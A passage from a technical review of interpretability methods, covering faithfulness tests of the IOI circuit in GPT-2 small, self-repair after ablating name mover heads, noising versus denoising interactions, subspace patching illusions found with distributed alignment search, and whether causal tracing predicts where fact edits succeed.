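- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
- *Minimality:* no edge in the circuit is as dispensable as a randomly added one.

The two circuits in compiled networks met all three ideals, while the IOI circuit met none. Its failure on independence means information useful for the task remains outside it. It also contains unnecessary edges, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

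These standards are demanding, and the circuit did far better on a weaker one, comparison with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

Even the removal test's result depended on what replaced the original activations. When the replacements came from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but this did not happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

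The evidence that the published heads are involved is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient. When Senthil Kumar ran a standard attribution search on the unmodified GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit it found that matched the condensed circuit's accuracy contained 61 heads, including 25 of Wang and colleagues' 26. The other 36 had no published role. Some may be unnecessary, since the search does not guarantee the smallest possible circuit, but the result suggests that the published circuit is more likely incomplete than mistaken.

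*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also distinguishes between the heads and the circuit as a whole. On two variants of the task, DoubleIO and TripleIO, the isolated circuit behaved in ways the original explanation did not predict, but its heads kept their functions. The full model reused the same heads, mainly with additional input connections. A low score for the isolated circuit can therefore come from missing connections even when the original account of what each head does is correct.

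## Why can removing an important head leave the answer unchanged?

Whether the name movers of the IOI circuit look essential can depend on the experiment. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the IOI study in *MURANO* to test a software framework for interpretability experiments. They patched corrupted activations into GPT-2 small one head at a time, at the last token. Patching the three name movers, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, lowered the logit difference more than patching any other head. But mean-ablating all three together raised it slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520.

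The two experiments differed in how much the rest of the model could respond to the change. In the first, Bayat Makou and colleagues held all other attention heads at their clean outputs, so no later head could react to the patch. They don't describe freezing the other heads during the mean ablation, and they don't say which prompts they used to compute the mean. They conclude only that the result doesn't show that the three heads are necessary, and they don't discuss why.

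The first experiment comes close to measuring a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score. The second measures its total effect, which also includes everything later components do differently once the head has changed. If later components make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair, the total effect can be near zero even though the direct effect is large.

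### Backup heads in the original study

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which led them to find eight backup name mover heads.

The eight heads behaved differently from one another before the knockout, although their label suggests spare copies. Four resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the second.

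Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the ordinary sense. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so ablating the name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 output, only how later parts of the model process it.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2.

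### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

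After the ablation, other attention layers contributed more and MLP layers suppressed the answer less, in proportions that varied with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers.

A toy model from the same paper shows why this difference matters. In it, one component writes a value x and a later component can add to it. If the later component always cancels whatever the first one writes, the output is zero whether or not x is present. If it adds x only when x is missing, the output is always x. Ablating the first component changes nothing in either case, but its contribution was reaching the output only in the second.

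Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The small rise in the MURANO result is therefore not unusual.

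### Repair without a repairer

Part of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of ablating a head in the last layer as

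change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. With invented numbers, take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50.

The replacement value affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only LayerNorm could change in response, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been raising it too. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed.

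LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. The share should be smaller when the metric is a logit difference, because rescaling by 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5.

A second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more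 than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more speculative explanation, in which each layer corrects the errors that remain in the residual stream's partial answer. If the name movers are missing, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head acts on it. In support, they observed backup heads moving names in ordinary text. These heads also began moving names on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't cover every kind of head.

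### What a patching effect contains

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ask what a patching score measures when a component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

Suppose a head outputs h and the rest of the model outputs b. Both are 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The final output is h + b − hb/4. Because of the last term, each part adds less to the output when the other is present, as with two heads that can do the same job.

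| h | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean) | 2 (clean) | 3 |
| 0 (corrupted) | 2 (clean) | 2 |
| 2 (clean) | 0 (corrupted) | 2 |
| 0 (corrupted) | 0 (corrupted) | 0 |

Noising the head lowers the output from 3 to 2, an effect of 1. Denoising it raises the output from 0 to 2, an effect of 2. The difference between the two is the interaction term, here −1. In general,

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

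interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

where each word in the second line stands for the output of one of the four runs. The identity follows from adding and subtracting the same outputs, so it holds for any network.

The interaction also depends on how different the two prompts are. If h and b fell only from 2 to 1, the noising effect would be 0.5, the denoising effect 0.75 and the interaction −0.25, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the component moves, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If the later computation is linear in that region, the interaction is zero however far the activations move. When they gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads in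 GPT-2 small from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how well noising and denoising agree. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names. With ABC prompts, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. Of 129 compiled Tracr programs, 99 had no measurable interaction, so a method can do well on them without accounting for interactions.

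The table shows some of the rank shifts with ABC prompts, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. A positive effect means the head's clean output helps the right answer. Ranks run from 1 to 144.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) |
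| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

Under noising, head 9.6 looks like one of the most harmful heads in the model, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found it among the three most helpful when they froze the other heads. The three name movers' noising effects add up to only 0.20, which makes a small total effect from removing all three less surprising, although their joint effect could differ from the sum.

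Restoring head 9.9 on an ABC prompt has a much larger effect than removing it from a clean prompt would suggest. One likely reason is that the negative name movers offset less of the head's effect on the ABC prompt, because that prompt doesn't contain "Mary" for them to attend to.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. It assigns almost no importance to heads that detect the repeated name, because the later heads that would use their signal are still processing a prompt with other names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore treat the interaction as a warning that a head's importance depends on the rest of the model, and don't recommend subtracting it to get a corrected score.

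### When heads are removed together

Components in a set can also interact with each other. In the example above, noising either part alone reduces performance by 1, but noising both reduces it by 3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in two early MLP layers on the task with spans of years. Ablating one layer reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating the other reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

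Larger sets of heads can interact in the opposite direction. Resampling the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while resampling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated. This reversal explains the same pattern in Shi and colleagues' removal test.

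The same method can test whether the backup heads take over. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each head's noising effect in the intact model and again after ablating the three name movers. The next table gives the effect in the intact model and the change after ablation. The last column gives slopes from a dose experiment in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A negative slope also means that a head helps more, or harms less, as the name movers' signal weakens.

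| Head | Effect in the intact model | Change after ablating the name movers | Slope in the dose experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | +0.10 | not clearly different from 0 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 | same layer, can't respond |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | +0.02 | not clearly different from 0 |
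| 9.0 | −0.02 | +0.01 | same layer, can't respond |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.018 |

The change in head 10.7 is larger than the changes in all eight backup heads combined, which sum to about 1.06. These are changes in total effects and needn't add up to the compensation in the output, but they suggest that much of the compensation comes from a harmful head becoming less harmful. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) barely changed. The largest gain among the backup heads was in 11.2, which hurts performance in the intact model.

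### Varying the strength of the intervention

An ordinary ablation compares a network only with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switched on when the first was removed or was already reacting in proportion to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* distinguishes these possibilities by changing the first component's signal in steps.

The scale, or dose, is defined by a pair of prompts with opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves the upstream component at its clean activation, −1 gives it the activation from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner, replacing it with 4 is a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero is a dose of −4. Zero ablation can therefore go far beyond a complete swap, and by a different amount for each pair. Resampling from a balanced set of matched prompts tends to land near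 +1 or −1, so it either changes the signal little or swaps it completely.

At each dose, the experiment measures how much a later component contributes to the answer. A component that switches on only when the signal is lost would give a flat line followed by a rise. A component that always works against the signal would give a steady slope:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. It opposes the upstream signal, and opposes it less as that signal weakens. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later neurons and directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

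For IOI, the experiment changed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the line, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. This fits McDougall and colleagues' (2023) earlier finding that 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. One of the seven, 11.6, appears in the paper as a backup head but isn't among Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

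Of the three heads that didn't follow the line, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight once the experimenters also held 10.7 fixed. Apparently, 11.10 had been receiving much of the name movers' signal through 10.7.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. The evidence is good for head 10.7 but weaker for a general rule. The intermediate doses lay between doses used in the fit, and on the true-or-false task a gentle curve predicted their effects better than a straight line, so the results support a smooth response but not specifically a linear one. As the paper acknowledges, the results also don't rule out that a component with almost no response in the intact model could switch on under ablation.

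The same ablation method can be mild for one head and extreme for another. Mean ablation gave the two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9.

### Does a name mover's effect carry over?

Researchers often measure a head's effect in an otherwise intact model and then reuse that measurement to explain the whole circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same after an S-inhibition head changes.

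Patching the heads one at a time can't show whether replacing the name mover's output has the same effect when the S-inhibition head is changed, because changing the S-inhibition head also changes the name mover's output. Kadu and colleagues therefore set both heads' outputs directly. They measured the effect of replacing the name mover's output twice, once with the S-inhibition head at its clean value and once with it changed. If the S-inhibition head makes no difference to that effect, the two measurements are equal.

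They were nearly equal, with a typical difference of 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, across 31 combinations of head pair and prompt. The largest difference within a combination was typically 17% of that effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small difference in all eight sentence templates.

Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. They had planned a comparison with heads that have no known role in IOI, but most of the differences for those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. S-inhibition heads are thought to act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and fixing the name mover's output removes that effect. So the result shows that the model combines the two heads' outputs almost additively, but not that the heads work independently.

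### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The carry-over result is compatible with Vaidvanathan and colleagues' interaction of −2.28 for head 9.9, although that interaction is about 300 times larger in magnitude than 0.007. Kadu and colleagues changed one other head, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the head's effect on two prompts with different names, where the rest of the model was also in a different state. A head's effect can stay constant when one upstream output changes and still depend heavily on the prompt.

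Compensation can occur even when the interaction is small. If a later head always cancels 70% of what a name mover writes, ablating the name mover produces only 30% of its direct effect in every context. The later head's response is linear, so the interaction is zero. Freezing later heads would reveal this kind of compensation, but comparing noising with denoising would not.

The clearest disagreement is over the backup heads. Wang and colleagues describe heads that take on a new role after the name movers fail, and in Rushing and Nanda's draft-and-correct explanation, later heads also compensate. The two 2026 studies that measured the heads individually both identify 10.7 as the main source of compensation and find little or no response in 10.1 and 10.10. Their agreement is reasonably strong evidence because they used different corrupted prompts and only Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated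 10.0. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 contribute more when the name movers are removed, but both also have a measurable slope at intermediate doses, which favours a gradual response over a switch.

The studies also disagree about how much LayerNorm's rescaling contributes to compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to rescaling, while Rushing and Nanda give a rough figure of 30%. Both could be right for their own experiments. The lower figure comes from an experiment that swapped in activations from a matched prompt, which needn't shrink the residual stream, and used a metric based on a difference between logits. Rushing and Nanda replaced heads with outputs from unrelated text and measured a single logit.

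The MURANO result therefore most likely occurred because head 10.7 stopped suppressing the right name, with some contribution from heads such as 11.2 and 10.2. Bayat Makou and colleagues could test this by repeating their mean ablation with 10.7 held at its clean output. If the logit difference then fell sharply, most of the apparent repair would have come from the change in 10.7.

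## Can patching a direction succeed through a pathway the model does not use?

The interventions so far replaced whole activations, such as a head's entire output. But researchers often want to change only one kind of information in an activation, such as which of two names came first. Many think models represent such information along directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, so it needn't match any single neuron. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions.

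Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch along one direction as

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where b is the activation in the run that the experimenter changes, a is the activation from the other run, and v is a vector of length 1. The dot product v·a measures how far a extends along v. The patch makes b extend as far along v as a does, and leaves b unchanged at right angles to v. To patch several directions at once, the experimenter puts them in the columns of a matrix V, at right angles to one another, and adds VVᵀ(a − b) to b.

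Suppose b is (1, 4) and a is (3, 0). Patching along (1, 0) gives (3, 4), which takes the first number from a and the second from b. Patching along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.2, 2.4). The first number is now lower than in either run, so a patch along a direction can create values that neither prompt produced.

### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

Experimenters rarely know in advance which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns directions by gradient descent:

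1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with a variable for the information of interest. For IOI, the variable could be whether the repeated name comes first.
2. For a pair of prompts, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer on the first prompt if this variable had its value from the second.
3. The network runs on the first prompt, with its activation patched from the second along the current directions.
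4. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. If h₁ represented x₁, patching h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives a first coordinate equal to x₁. Patching that coordinate instead raises the sum to 1.88, which changes the output to "true".

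On a harder task, where a network judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, DAS reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best set of individual neurons found by brute-force search. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on random, untrained networks. It couldn't beat chance in small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They took the small-network result as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but the larger networks suggest that it sometimes can if it has enough dimensions to search.

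DAS scores a direction only by the output after the patch. Some formulations, such as the one in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), set aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. But a loss based on the output alone doesn't stop the trained direction from using such activity.

### Combining two directions that do nothing alone

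A patch along a direction can change the output only if two conditions hold. The two prompts must produce different values along the direction, and later components must respond to a change along it. A direction that the model uses to carry the information meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues showed that a mixture of two unrelated directions can meet them too:

- A *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts, but no later component responds to it.
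- A *dormant* direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has nearly the same value on both prompts.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix W converts the activations of an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

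Let n be a disconnected direction and d a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Their equal mixture is v = (n + d)/√2. Since d·a and d·b are nearly equal, only n contributes to the difference along v:

v·a − v·b ≈ (n·a − n·b)/√2

The patch adds this multiple of v to the activation. W then deletes the part along n, which leaves a change in the layer's output of

½ (n·a − n·b) W d

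The prompts differ along n, which can't affect the output, and patching along a mixture of n and d converts that difference into movement along d, which can. Patching along either direction alone would do nothing, because W deletes n and the prompts don't differ along d. If the mixture is at an angle α from n, the factor ½ becomes cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect favours equal parts of n and d.

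The smallest example in the paper is a network with three hidden units. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden layer (x, 0, x), then multiplies that by (0, 2, 1) and sums the results, so the output is x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the effect of patching in activations from x′ = 3 when the network runs on x = 1.

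| What the experimenter patches | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, both in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, the values along the direction are 1/√2 and 3/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1, 0). The output is then 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3. But the third unit still holds 1, and the second unit holds a value that no input can give it.

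The fourth and sixth rows have a parallel in a transformer, where the first two units correspond to an MLP layer and the third to the residual stream, which carries information past that layer. Replacing the whole MLP activation has no effect, but replacing its value along one direction has the full effect.

### A trained direction in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP

Makelov and colleagues looked for this situation in IOI. The layer-8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal about the repeated name's position, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

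Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the MLP's neurons at the last token, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". If the patch reverses the position signal, the model should favour the repeated name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template absent from training.

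Their main measure is the percentage by which patching reduces the logit difference. A fall above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average. The second column gives the share of patches after which the model's top prediction was the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
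| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 106.5% | 40.6% |

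Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching only the trained direction removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts.

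The disconnected part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the rest of the direction did. Makelov and colleagues then measured how much the MLP's output contributed to the direction that the name movers read. This contribution hardly depended on name order in the normal model, but after the patch the dependence was strong and in the opposite sense.

The MLP might represent position in more than one dimension, which a single direction would miss, so the researchers also tested 100 trained directions. Patching these removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each direction into its disconnected part and the remainder and patched all the parts separately, so that one part could no longer drive the other. This reduced the effect to 17%. The same split in the residual stream left the effect at about 200%.

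They also tested whether the direction depended on anything the MLP had learned. They built an MLP with random weights, trained a direction in it, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching the direction in the real MLP. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there can rely only on information the layer receives from the residual stream and on later components that respond to the layer's output.

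This is also why Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. Suppose one component sends information through the residual stream to a later one, with an MLP layer between them. The layer's neurons will usually respond to the information in some way, including along disconnected directions. Its output matrix can write to every direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. The conditions for a misleading patch therefore exist even if the layer plays no part in the task. Their evidence that the problem is common is mostly theoretical, though they also found that the neurons' activity preserves distinctions present in the residual stream. They demonstrated the full effect only for IOI and factual recall.

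### Why the directions in the residual stream look faithful

Makelov and colleagues judged both directions in the residual stream to be faithful, meaning that the model uses them to carry the position signal. They therefore did not conclude that DAS always fails.

They computed one of these directions without measuring the effect of any patch. For each of the three name mover heads, they calculated how the difference between its attention scores for the two names changes with the residual stream, then averaged this gradient over heads and prompts. The resulting direction shifts attention between the names most efficiently. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for unrelated directions with this many dimensions.

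Unlike the MLP direction, neither the trained direction nor the gradient in the residual stream depended on a disconnected part. The residual stream has no direction that every later component ignores, so the researchers instead removed the part that the three name movers' queries can't read. This lowered the effect of the trained direction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The part that the queries can read makes up 91% of the trained direction's length and 98% of the gradient's, compared with about half for a random direction. The test is imperfect because other heads also read the residual stream, and the removed part still had an effect of 13.9% on its own.

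Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values along the trained direction for the two name orders, which matches their role in the published circuit. At a given token, everything that earlier components pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, so a signal can't go around the patch the way it can go around an MLP layer.

The agreement with the gradient and the circuit is stronger evidence than the size of the effect. The trained direction had a larger effect than even the whole residual stream that contains it. In similar cases, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes the excess largely to the training objective.

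### Why a fact edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact

The same reasoning may explain a puzzle about factual recall. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to an MLP layer's output matrix, from W to W + abᵀ. For a vector of neuron activations x, the edit adds (b·x) a to the layer's output, so b determines which activations trigger the edit and a is the vector it adds. For example, to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, ROME sets b so that activations for the tower trigger the edit, and a so that the model outputs "Rome".

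If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. They traced each fact with noise and windows of five MLP layers, and edited it at several layers. Their rewrite score measures how much an edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

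The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, so the high scores don't fully account for the result. Across these tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation in edit success explained by the choice of layer. The relationship was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely resembles the tracing experiment, but even then the layer predicted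 success far better.

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and left open how this was possible. Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on the similarity between an edit and a patch. A patch from activation x′ into x along v changes the layer's output by

(v·x′ − v·x) Wv

Patching a direction in an MLP layer resembles making a rank-one edit to the layer's weights. Both scale one fixed output vector by an amount that depends on the activation along one direction. Makelov and colleagues proved that, for every such patch, some rank-one edit changes the layer's output at the patched token by exactly the same amount. The edit also affects other tokens, but in GPT-2 XL the patch and the edit had nearly the same effect on the answer.

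The reverse is only approximately true. The vector v has length 1, which limits how strongly a patch can act, so the experiment used vectors of any length and set the value along v to zero instead of taking it from another prompt. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME's edits. Removing its disconnected part brought every rewrite score below 0.001.

An edit can therefore succeed if the layer's neurons distinguish the subject from others, even along directions that normally have no effect. The edit itself connects those directions to the output, so the layer need not have stored the old fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider such an edit illusory, since its purpose is to change the model. However, its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

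This account fits Hase and colleagues' result, but it doesn't show that every successful edit works this way. The comparison covered only the rewrite score and the overall size of the change to the layer's output, and didn't test whether related facts changed in the same way. The account also doesn't show that tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues concluded that finding where a representation carries information, as tracing does, is a different question from finding where an edit is most effective.

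### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and Geiger, who led the work on DAS, responded with several colleagues in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and object to Makelov et al.'s definition and experiments.

They define the illusion as the effect of patching along a direction minus the effect of patching along only its connected part, and they classify the direction as illusory if the difference is large. They then apply this test to the third unit of the three-unit network, with direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected. By their calculation, the connected part keeps only 20% of the effect. With x = 1 and x′ = 3, patching along it would raise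 the output to 1.4 instead of 3, so the test wrongly classifies the third unit's direction as illusory.

But this calculation depends on the vector's length. The connected part has a length of only 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, and claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger. In this network, rescaling removes the illusion, because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the hidden layer (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3, which is the full effect.

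Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on the toy network. Only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, so every direction has the same connected part. With rescaling, the good direction and the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 both pass. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the good direction. The layer-8 MLP has up to 768 connected dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

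Wu and colleagues also argue that a good description of how a network represents something may include a disconnected part, because inputs produce only some of the possible activations in a layer, and the differences between those activations will usually extend into disconnected directions. Wu and colleagues agree that misleading directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as facts about the geometry of representations. If anyone found convincing examples, they would treat them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

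They don't think the IOI experiment provides one. The trained MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, although the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time. In their own work, accuracies of around 85% are common, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring the fall in the logit difference. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still predicts the right name.

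The example is correct, but the IOI effect was much larger. The average logit difference on these sentences was about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing that difference by 46.7% makes the right name only about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this is a substantial effect for one component, because four heads write the position signal, so patching one component need not change the answer. Still, a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction and avoided the false conclusion.

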